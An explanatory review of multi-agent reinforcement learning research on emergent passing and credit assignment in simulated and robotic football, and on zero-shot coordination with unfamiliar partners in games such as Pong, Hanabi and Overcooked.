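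For roughly the first day of training, the players learned to run, get up after a fall and win the ball, and both team-mates increasingly crowded around it. They then began to divide the work, with one player near the ball while the other often ran upfield. When at least one team-mate was near the ball, the share of time that only one was there rose above 85% by 80 billion steps, or six weeks. The new shaping reward may explain part of this change, but it cannot explain the timing, because it also applied while the players were still crowding.

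After those six weeks, 6% of touches were passes of at least 5 metres, and about 40% of these passes travelled more than 10 metres. Dribbling lowers the share of touches that are passes, since a player that dribbles with nine touches and passes with the tenth passes with only 10% of its touches. Liu and colleagues mention that a single kick usually involves contact over two or three time steps. If each of those steps counts as a touch, passes make up a considerably larger share of kicks.

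The humanoids also came to depend more on where the other players were. After five hours of training, moving the ball changed a player's action probabilities 40 times as much as moving its team-mate did. By the end of training, it changed them less than five times as much.

### What 60% means in the passing test

The humanoid study has its own passing test. The player with the ball starts deep in its own half, its team-mate waits near the halfway line on the left or right wing, and two defenders stand in the centre. The player scores 1 if its first forward kick goes towards the team-mate's side and 0 if it goes towards the other side. It scores 0.5 if it kicks backwards or a defender reaches the ball first. A player that ignores its team-mate therefore averages 50%.

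The average fell below 50% early in training, perhaps because the players were keeping out of each other's way, an explanation Liu and colleagues suggest for a related measure. The average later rose to 60%. A player would get the same average if it always aimed at its team-mate's side in one episode out of five and picked a side at random in the rest, since 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6.

The neutral scores may hide a stronger effect. If half the episodes scored 0.5, the player must have chosen the correct side in 70% of the others. The test also counts a kick to the correct wing in full even if the team-mate never reaches the ball.

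The players' value estimates tended to rise when the ball travelled towards the team-mate's wing. The correlation was negative for roughly the first ten hours, then reached between 0.2 and 0.4 for both players. So the agents had learned that a ball moving that way was more likely to lead to a goal, but the correlation was still weak.

### Rewarding passes directly

The group also trained a version with two extra rewards, one for kicking the ball towards a team-mate and one for spreading out to control more of the pitch. These players performed reasonably well, but generally worse than those without the extra rewards, and the ball moved towards the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly on average. Liu and colleagues trained three populations for each version, so the comparison is better evidence than a single run would be. It does not show that rewarding passes is always a mistake, because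 they changed two rewards at once and suspect that 16 agents were too few to tune the additional weights.

Other groups reward team play more explicitly. *Diversity is Strength* gives some agents 0.1 for a "secondary attack", a tenth of the reward for a goal, to improve their passing. Their passing is therefore less emergent than that of agents rewarded only for goals. Other agents in the paper receive a small reward for holding the ball, which makes their play more cautious.

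The reward for holding the ball in *Diversity is Strength* (2023) is small enough to make endless holding unattractive. It is 0.0003, so if players receive it at every time step, they would need more than 3,300 steps to earn as much as they do from one goal.

### Who gets the credit for a goal

Whether a pass is worthwhile depends on who receives the reward for the goal. In an invented example, a player with the ball has a 20% chance of scoring alone. A pass reaches its team-mate 70% of the time, and the team-mate then scores 40% of the time, which makes 28% overall. Ignoring everything that happens later, a goal reward of 1 gives the player with the ball these expected rewards:

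| Who receives the reward | Go alone | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Only the scorer | 0.20 | 0 |
| Both team-mates | 0.20 | 0.28 |

If only the scorer is rewarded, a player should never pass unless it expects the ball back. With a team reward, passing is the better choice, but a player may also leave the work to its team-mate, as happened with the independent learners in grid soccer. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) traces this "lazy agent problem" to agents' difficulty in telling what they contributed to a joint reward. It can start when one player learns to score before the other. When the second player then tries new actions, it mostly gets in the way and lowers the reward for both, so it learns to do little.

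*Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (2020) describes the same trade-off in computer networks, where individual rewards discourage laziness. In football, individual rewards for getting to the ball have a drawback, because both team-mates can earn them by chasing it. Both studies by Liu and colleagues combined a team reward for goals with an individual reward for running to the ball.

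Population-based training also helps assign credit to individual agents. In the 2019 study, a lazy agent could win a match because it had a good partner, but partners were drawn at random, so its rating would fall over many matches. In the humanoid study, each team consisted of two copies of the same agent, so a lazy agent could not rely on a better partner.

Direct comparisons of the two kinds of reward give mixed results. *On Multi-Agent Learning in Team Sports Games* (2019) trained one agent in a two-against-two game alongside a scripted team-mate. The agent received ±1 for goals, 0.8 when its team gained the ball and −0.8 when its team lost it. It learned no useful way to attack or defend. When the ±0.8 depended only on whether the agent itself gained or lost the ball, it learned to play in attack. When it was also penalised for its team-mate's losses, it learned a more defensive style.

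By contrast, *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) found little difference between team and individual rewards in the video game Space Invaders, based on one run per algorithm with each type of reward. Players score often in that game and can do so without help, so an agent may get enough evidence about its own actions even when its reward includes another player's points. Neither study compared rewarding only the scorer of a goal with rewarding the whole team, which is the comparison most relevant to passing.

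### Identical and diverse players

Team-mates may also crowd the ball because they follow the same policy. In *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) kept the rewards fixed and varied how different the team-mates' policies had to be. All players on a team shared a reward for goals, a penalty for conceding and a smaller reward for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. The players trained against hand-programmed opponents that gradually became stronger.

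Each player's action is the sum of a part common to the whole team and a part of its own:

action = common part + (desired diversity ÷ current diversity) × individual part

Diversity here is the average difference between the actions that team-mates would choose in the same situation. Suppose the common part moves a player towards the ball at speed 0.6, and two players' individual parts are +0.1 and −0.1, so the current diversity is 0.2. If the desired diversity is 0.4, the method doubles the individual parts, and the players move at 0.8 and 0.4. If the desired diversity is zero, both move at 0.6.

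In two-against-two matches, players with identical policies often all chased the ball. In sample plays from more diverse teams, one player dribbled while its teammate ran towards the goal, then passed the ball to that teammate. In five-against-five matches, a goalkeeper emerged in the diverse teams. But without a limit on diversity, five-player teams that could kick became so diverse that they failed to learn the task.

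Bettini and colleagues then matched the best diverse team of five against the best identical one. The diverse team had more of the ball and won 50.6% of 10,000 matches, drawing or losing the rest. The advantage was measurable, but both teams had scored almost every time against the programmed opponents, so crowding had not stopped the identical players from learning to win. The training results come from three runs for each setting, and the evidence for passing is a few example plays.

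Two players with identical policies can still pass, because they see the pitch from different places and so can act differently. The player nearer the ball can go for it while the other moves into space. The humanoid teams did this, although both players were copies of one agent. Requiring diversity probably makes a division of labour easier to discover, especially when the rewards would otherwise send everyone to the ball.

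### Removing the shaping rewards

In *MARLadona*, Li, Bjelonic and colleagues (2024) used shaping rewards only to help the agents start learning. Their players can move in any direction and kick a ball within reach, and a single policy controls every player on the team.

| Reward | Weight | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring or conceding | ±100 | whole team | always |
| Ball leaves the field | −1 | whole team | always |
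| Collision | −1 | the player | always |
| Ball's speed towards the goal | 2 | whole team | early training |
| Running to a distant ball | 0.5 | the player | early training |
| Facing the ball | 0.025 | the player | early training |

The last three rewards stop permanently once the team wins 75% of its matches against its training opponents. Agents that never had them failed to reach the ball. Agents that kept them throughout learned decent football, but won only 12 of 100 matches against the standard agents and drew 5. The shaping rewards were therefore necessary at first but harmful later. Population-based training had a similar effect more gradually by lowering the weight on running to the ball.

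According to Li and colleagues, most of the sophisticated team play appeared after the early stage of training, by which time the shaping rewards had been removed. This matters for passing because, without those rewards, a player gained nothing from kicking the ball upfield unless it helped to produce a goal.

The agents won 66.8% of their three-against-three matches against HELIOS and lost 29%. HELIOS is a hand-programmed team whose software has won six world championships in RoboCup's two-dimensional simulation league. The agents also passed more consistently than HELIOS did. However, HELIOS was playing in a different simulator from its own, where Li and colleagues could only approximate the movements and kicks it was designed to use.

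The agents trained with at most three players a side but could still pass in matches of eleven against eleven. In those larger matches, they often bunched together, which sometimes stopped the game. Li and colleagues also tried the policy in a simulator for NAO humanoid robots. The players' movement and positioning carried over reasonably well, but their kicks did not.

### Real robots

Since then, the clearest progress has been in the physical skills that passing requires. *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) reports real humanoid robots that walk reliably and adapt their kicks to the positions of the ball and goal, but lists collaborative passing among what they cannot yet do. *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (2026) adds dribbling and trapping the ball on a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid. A robot that can trap the ball can receive a pass, but these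 experiments used one robot at a time and left team play to future work.

*B-Human '26* (2026) describes team play by real robots, with up to eleven a side. It draws on earlier RoboCup work on positioning and tactics, as well as on a kicking method that uses reinforcement learning. Passes in such a system are weak evidence that a reward for goals leads robots to pass, because people designed much of the team play.

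*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Real-Time Decision-Making in Robotic Soccer for Virtual Environments* (2025) claims state-of-the-art passing accuracy. Accuracy alone does not show whether players aim at their team-mates, since a team-mate that anticipates play well can make a careless kick look accurate.

### Aimed passes and lucky ones

Some of the passes in these studies were probably kicks upfield that a team-mate happened to reach first. Both studies by Liu and colleagues rewarded moving the ball towards the goal, and both identified passes by who touched the ball next, regardless of where the kicker was aiming.

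The best evidence that the players aimed their passes comes from the 2019 passing test. A player that ignored its team-mate and kicked to one side could succeed often with the team-mate on that side, but it would then succeed less often with the team-mate on the other. If each kick could reach only one side, the two success rates could not add up to more than 100%. The trained team's 76 and 56 passes per 100 episodes add up to 132. This is not quite proof, because an episode can contain more than one pass and a fast team-mate might collect a ball that was not aimed at it. But interceptions also fell sharply, and the two results together make chance an unlikely explanation.

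The humanoids aimed less reliably, and their cooperation is easier to see in the player without the ball. That player left the ball to its team-mate, ran upfield and increasingly received long passes in places where a goal was likely. Even if the kick was only roughly aimed, the run to meet it was part of a coordinated play. The rewards did not specify that run, although the second player no longer earned reward for chasing the ball.

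Counting backward passes would separate the two explanations better than counting all passes. A kick away from the opponents' goal loses shaping reward, so training gives a player little incentive to make one unless a team-mate is likely to use the ball well. If backward passes became more common during training, and their direction changed when the experimenters moved the team-mate, luck would be an unlikely explanation.

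## Playing with partners and opponents not met in training

Most of the rallies and passes described so far were between agents that had trained together. Tests with other partners and opponents show whether these agents learned to play the game in general or only with each other.

### Pong against new opponents

In the journal version of the Pong study, Tampuu and colleagues compared two agents trained with the ordinary rewards of +1 and −1. One trained against another learning agent, the other against the program that controls the opposing paddle in the one-player game. The two agents played each other ten times after every round of training. At first the agent trained against the program won, because it had faced a competent opponent from the start, while the other agent had begun against a beginner. After 50 rounds, the agent trained against a learner won by an average score of 21–2.

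Both agents also played against a hand-coded paddle programmed to keep its centre level with the ball. Its four versions chose a new move every one, two, three or four frames, and those that chose more often followed the ball more smoothly. The two trained agents chose a move every four frames.

| Frames between the hand-coded paddle's choices | Agent trained against a learner | Agent trained against the built-in program |
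|---|---|---|
| 1 | lost by 1.3 points on average | lost |
| 2 | won by 4.3 points on average | lost |
| 3 | won 21–2 | lost |
| 4 | won 21–2 | lost |

Tampuu and colleagues explain that the second agent had overfitted, meaning its play suited its training opponent so closely that it worked badly against others. It had learned to exploit an apparent weakness in the built-in program, and it also made simple mistakes. A trick that beats the built-in program keeps working because the program never changes, whereas a learning opponent can adapt until the trick fails.

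The margins are large enough to show that one agent was much better than the other. They are weaker evidence that one way of training is better, because the comparison appears to rest on one agent of each kind, and the four hand-coded paddles all follow the same rule. The learning opponent also made random moves throughout training, which may have produced some of the variety that the group attributes to its learning. Training an agent against a fixed copy of a good network that makes the same random moves would help to separate the effect of the opponent's learning from that of its random moves.

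### Why partners are harder than opponents

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, argue that unfamiliar partners cause more trouble than unfamiliar opponents. They illustrate this with two small games in which an agent moves first and a person second. In the competitive game, the agent expects the person's best reply and picks the move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 if the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent picks the move that earns both players 8 points if the person replies well, but both get only 1 if the person makes a mistake.

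The agent is safe against unfamiliar opponents in the competitive game only because it prepared for an opponent's best reply. The Pong agent trained against the built-in program lacked this protection because it had prepared for one flawed opponent. Cooperating agents face a further problem, because even a skilled partner may have learned a different way to cooperate.

The cooperating Pong agents kept their longest rallies going along the upper edge, but the lower edge should work as well. If half of all trained pairs settled at each edge, two agents from different pairs would have learned different edges half the time. Tampuu and colleagues did not pair cooperators from separate training runs, so this is an inference. Mismatched agents might still keep a rally going, because each sees the ball and could follow it to the other edge.

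The group stored its networks, so it could have run a first test without more training. Two of its pairs, trained at ρ = −1 and ρ = −0.75, had learned to sustain long rallies. Swapping one paddle between these pairs would show whether the paddles could still sustain long rallies with a new partner.

### The lever game and other-play

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, reduce the problem to a single choice in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. They get a reward only if they pull the same lever, and the reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The levers are otherwise identical.

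Two agents that train together learn to pull the same lever, one of the nine worth 1. Another pair probably learns to pull a different one, so agents from different pairs match about one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. They would score 0.9 every time if both pulled the remaining lever, but agents don't learn this in self-play because a pair that trains together can score more by settling on a lever worth 1.

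Agents that have not trained together can coordinate on the 0.9 lever because no other lever has that reward. If all ten levers gave a reward of 1, these agents could average no more than 0.1. Lowering one lever's reward to 0.9 raises their best possible average to 0.9, but does not affect agents trained by self-play, which ignore that lever.

Other-play, the training method Hu and colleagues propose, makes agents look for choices of this kind. It uses relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping two levers that pay the same. In each training game, every agent gets its own random relabelling, so a pair can't rely on both agents meaning the same thing by "lever 3". The agents learn to maximise

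the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ

where π₁ and π₂ are the two agents' policies, φ(π₂) is the second policy after relabelling, and J is the total reward the two can expect. If both policies always pull lever 3, the relabelled partner pulls each of the nine better levers equally often, so J averages 1/9. The 0.9 lever has no equal to swap with, so pulling it still earns 0.9. Over 30 training runs, other-play agents settled on that lever and did as well with strangers as with their training partners.

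In Pong, one could apply other-play by showing one agent the screen upside down and swapping its up and down actions. The rule "go to the upper edge" would then send the two paddles to opposite edges. The rule "go to the edge nearer the ball" would still send them to the same edge, because both agents can see which edge that is.

The designer has to know which relabellings leave the game unchanged. Hu and colleagues also argue that if one player uses other-play, its partner cannot do better by using anything else. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) accepts the method as a solution to the lever game but calls the original proof of optimality informal.

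### Strangers in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues also tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players use a limited supply of hints to tell each other about their cards' colours and numbers, and the highest possible score is 25. The researchers used colour swaps as the relabellings because they leave the game unchanged. They trained twelve agents with each method, varying the network design and the random seed, then paired agents from separate runs in cross-play.

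| Training method | Score with training partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with a prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The agents' scores with their training partners are almost identical and do not predict how well they will play with new partners. In one failed pairing of self-play agents, the first agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but the second took it to mean "play your second card".

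In the prediction task, agents had to learn whether a card was playable, discardable or unknown. The task doesn't use symmetry, yet it improved cross-play slightly more than other-play did. Hu and colleagues suggest that it encourages agents to act on what they know about the cards. Other-play still allows some private codes. One other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are relabelled.

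The researchers then asked 20 people from a board-game club to play one game with each of two agents. People averaged 15.75 points with an agent trained with both other-play and the prediction task, and 9.15 with a strong self-play agent. The other-play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed, so a high cross-play score does not guarantee good play with people.

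### Overcooked with human partners

Carroll and colleagues studied human partners in more detail, using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both receive 20 points for each soup, and a game lasts 400 time steps. The researchers used five kitchens, some with narrow passages and others where the cooks had to divide the work.

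Some agents trained by self-play, and others trained in small populations whose members practised with one another. Other networks learned to imitate people from recordings of them playing together. One of these human models was the training partner for a third kind of agent. Another, trained on different recordings, stood in for a person in the tests.

Agents trained by self-play or in populations scored very well with agents like themselves but much worse with the human model. They struggled to match even a network that simply imitated people. The human model's limited skill explains only part of this gap, because an agent trained with that same model scored much higher with it. Agents trained with the other human model came closer to that higher score.

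The differences were smaller with real people. Each of 60 participants played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents trained with a human model did better than the other two types in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Their overall advantage over self-play agents was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but this analysis left out games in which participants barely tried to cooperate. With those games included, the evidence was weaker (p = 0.06). Carroll and colleagues suspect that people narrowed the gap by learning how their partner played, which the human model could not do.

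Some of the failures seem to come from clashing conventions. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot. People used both, so an agent might wait for a soup from the top pot while its human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents acted as if everyone would move in one direction during each part of the task. If a person came the other way, the agent kept bumping into them until the person moved aside.

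However, these agents may have failed simply because they had little experience of the situations people put them in. Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation unlikely but did not rule it out. *OvercookedV2* (2025) gives good evidence for it. After agents trained on a wider range of situations, the gap between self-play and cross-play almost disappeared in one kitchen, and no pairing failed completely in two others. The paper concludes that most of these kitchens have few alternative conventions, and that lack of experience causes most of the gap.

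Conventions still seem to matter when agents play with people. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played in the ring-shaped kitchen with agents trained in different ways. People averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner and scored higher with an agent that had learned to work with several conventions. The convention learned through self-play suited people in only half of the situations where the choice of convention mattered.

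For Pong, the remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If a paddle fails at the lower edge because it has rarely practised there, starting training rallies from varied positions might be enough. If it can play at both edges but waits at the wrong one, the agents also need a way to choose the same edge.

### When one agent gives way

Some arrangements favour one agent over the other, unlike the choice of edge in Pong. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, trained two deep Q-networks to cross a 64-by-64 grid. The agents started in symmetrical positions with the same reward scheme. Each received a reward for reaching the opposite side, a small penalty for every time step, and a large penalty for colliding or leaving on the wrong side.

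When two agents approached head-on or crossed paths at right angles, one learned to go straight across while the other learned to step aside or wait. According to Reddi and Vinnicombe, the agent that first found the reward took the direct route, and the other learned to work around it.

The table illustrates their explanation with invented rewards, giving A's first and B's second:

| | B goes straight | B gives way |
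|---|---|---|
| A goes straight | −10, −10 | 10, 8 |
| A gives way | 8, 10 | 8, 8 |

If one agent goes straight and the other gives way, neither gains by changing its policy alone. The outcome is unequal, but it earns the pair 18 points in total, compared with 16 if both give way. Giving each agent the sum of both rewards, which encourages cooperation in the Pong dilemma, would therefore not make these roles more equal.

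Agents that did not train together may have learned roles that clash. If each agent is equally likely to have learned to go straight or to give way, two such agents will both go straight a quarter of the time, both give way a quarter of the time and take different roles half the time. Their average reward is 4 each, compared with 9 for agents that trained together. A rule based on position, such as giving way to whoever comes from the right, would prevent these clashes when paths cross at right angles, but both agents would have to learn the same rule.

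Reddi and Vinnicombe did not test their agents with unfamiliar partners or opponents, and they do not say how many times they repeated the training. Their results show that equal rewards can produce unequal roles, but not how often this happens.

### More randomness during training

Agents can become better partners for strangers without the designer having to list a game's symmetries. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) did this by increasing the entropy bonus commonly used in training. Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the available actions, so the bonus encourages agents to keep choosing partly at random. A private arrangement between partners then helps less during training, because the partner often departs from it. After training, the researchers removed the randomness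 by having each agent always take its most probable action.

They prove that with a large enough bonus, agents reach the same policies wherever they start, and that these policies treat equivalent choices alike. The proof covers an idealised learner that stores its policy in a table and follows the exact direction of improvement. The experiments used ordinary neural networks, with these results in Hanabi:

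| Players | Weight of the bonus | Score with training partners | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 24.09 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, a stronger bonus almost eliminated the difference between scores with training partners and scores with strangers, and it lowered the score with training partners by only 0.03 points. Agents with a different network design scored 24.46 in two-player cross-play and 23.59 with five players. The best earlier method in the comparison, which was designed for play with strangers, scored 24.30 with two players. These averages come from only four or five training runs per method, and all the strangers had trained in the same way, so they do not show how well the agents would play with people.

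A stronger bonus also improved cross-play in Overcooked. This fits either explanation of the earlier failures, because agents that act more randomly encounter more situations and rely less on private arrangements with their training partners.

The method has limits. In Yokai, another cooperative game, it closed the gap between playing with training partners and playing with strangers only when the bonus was so strong that the agents could no longer learn effectively. Forkel and colleagues also describe a simple game in which both players receive 3 for matching on either of two actions, 2 for matching on a third, and nothing otherwise. Their method leads agents to choose one of the first two actions, so strangers average 1.5, although the third would give them 2 every time.

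The method should also fail in the lever game, which has the same structure. With a partner that chooses almost at random, a lever with a reward of 1 yields about 0.1 on average, and the 0.9 lever yields about 0.09. The agents would learn to prefer the nine better levers, and once the researchers removed the randomness, agents that had not trained together would again choose the same lever only about one time in nine.
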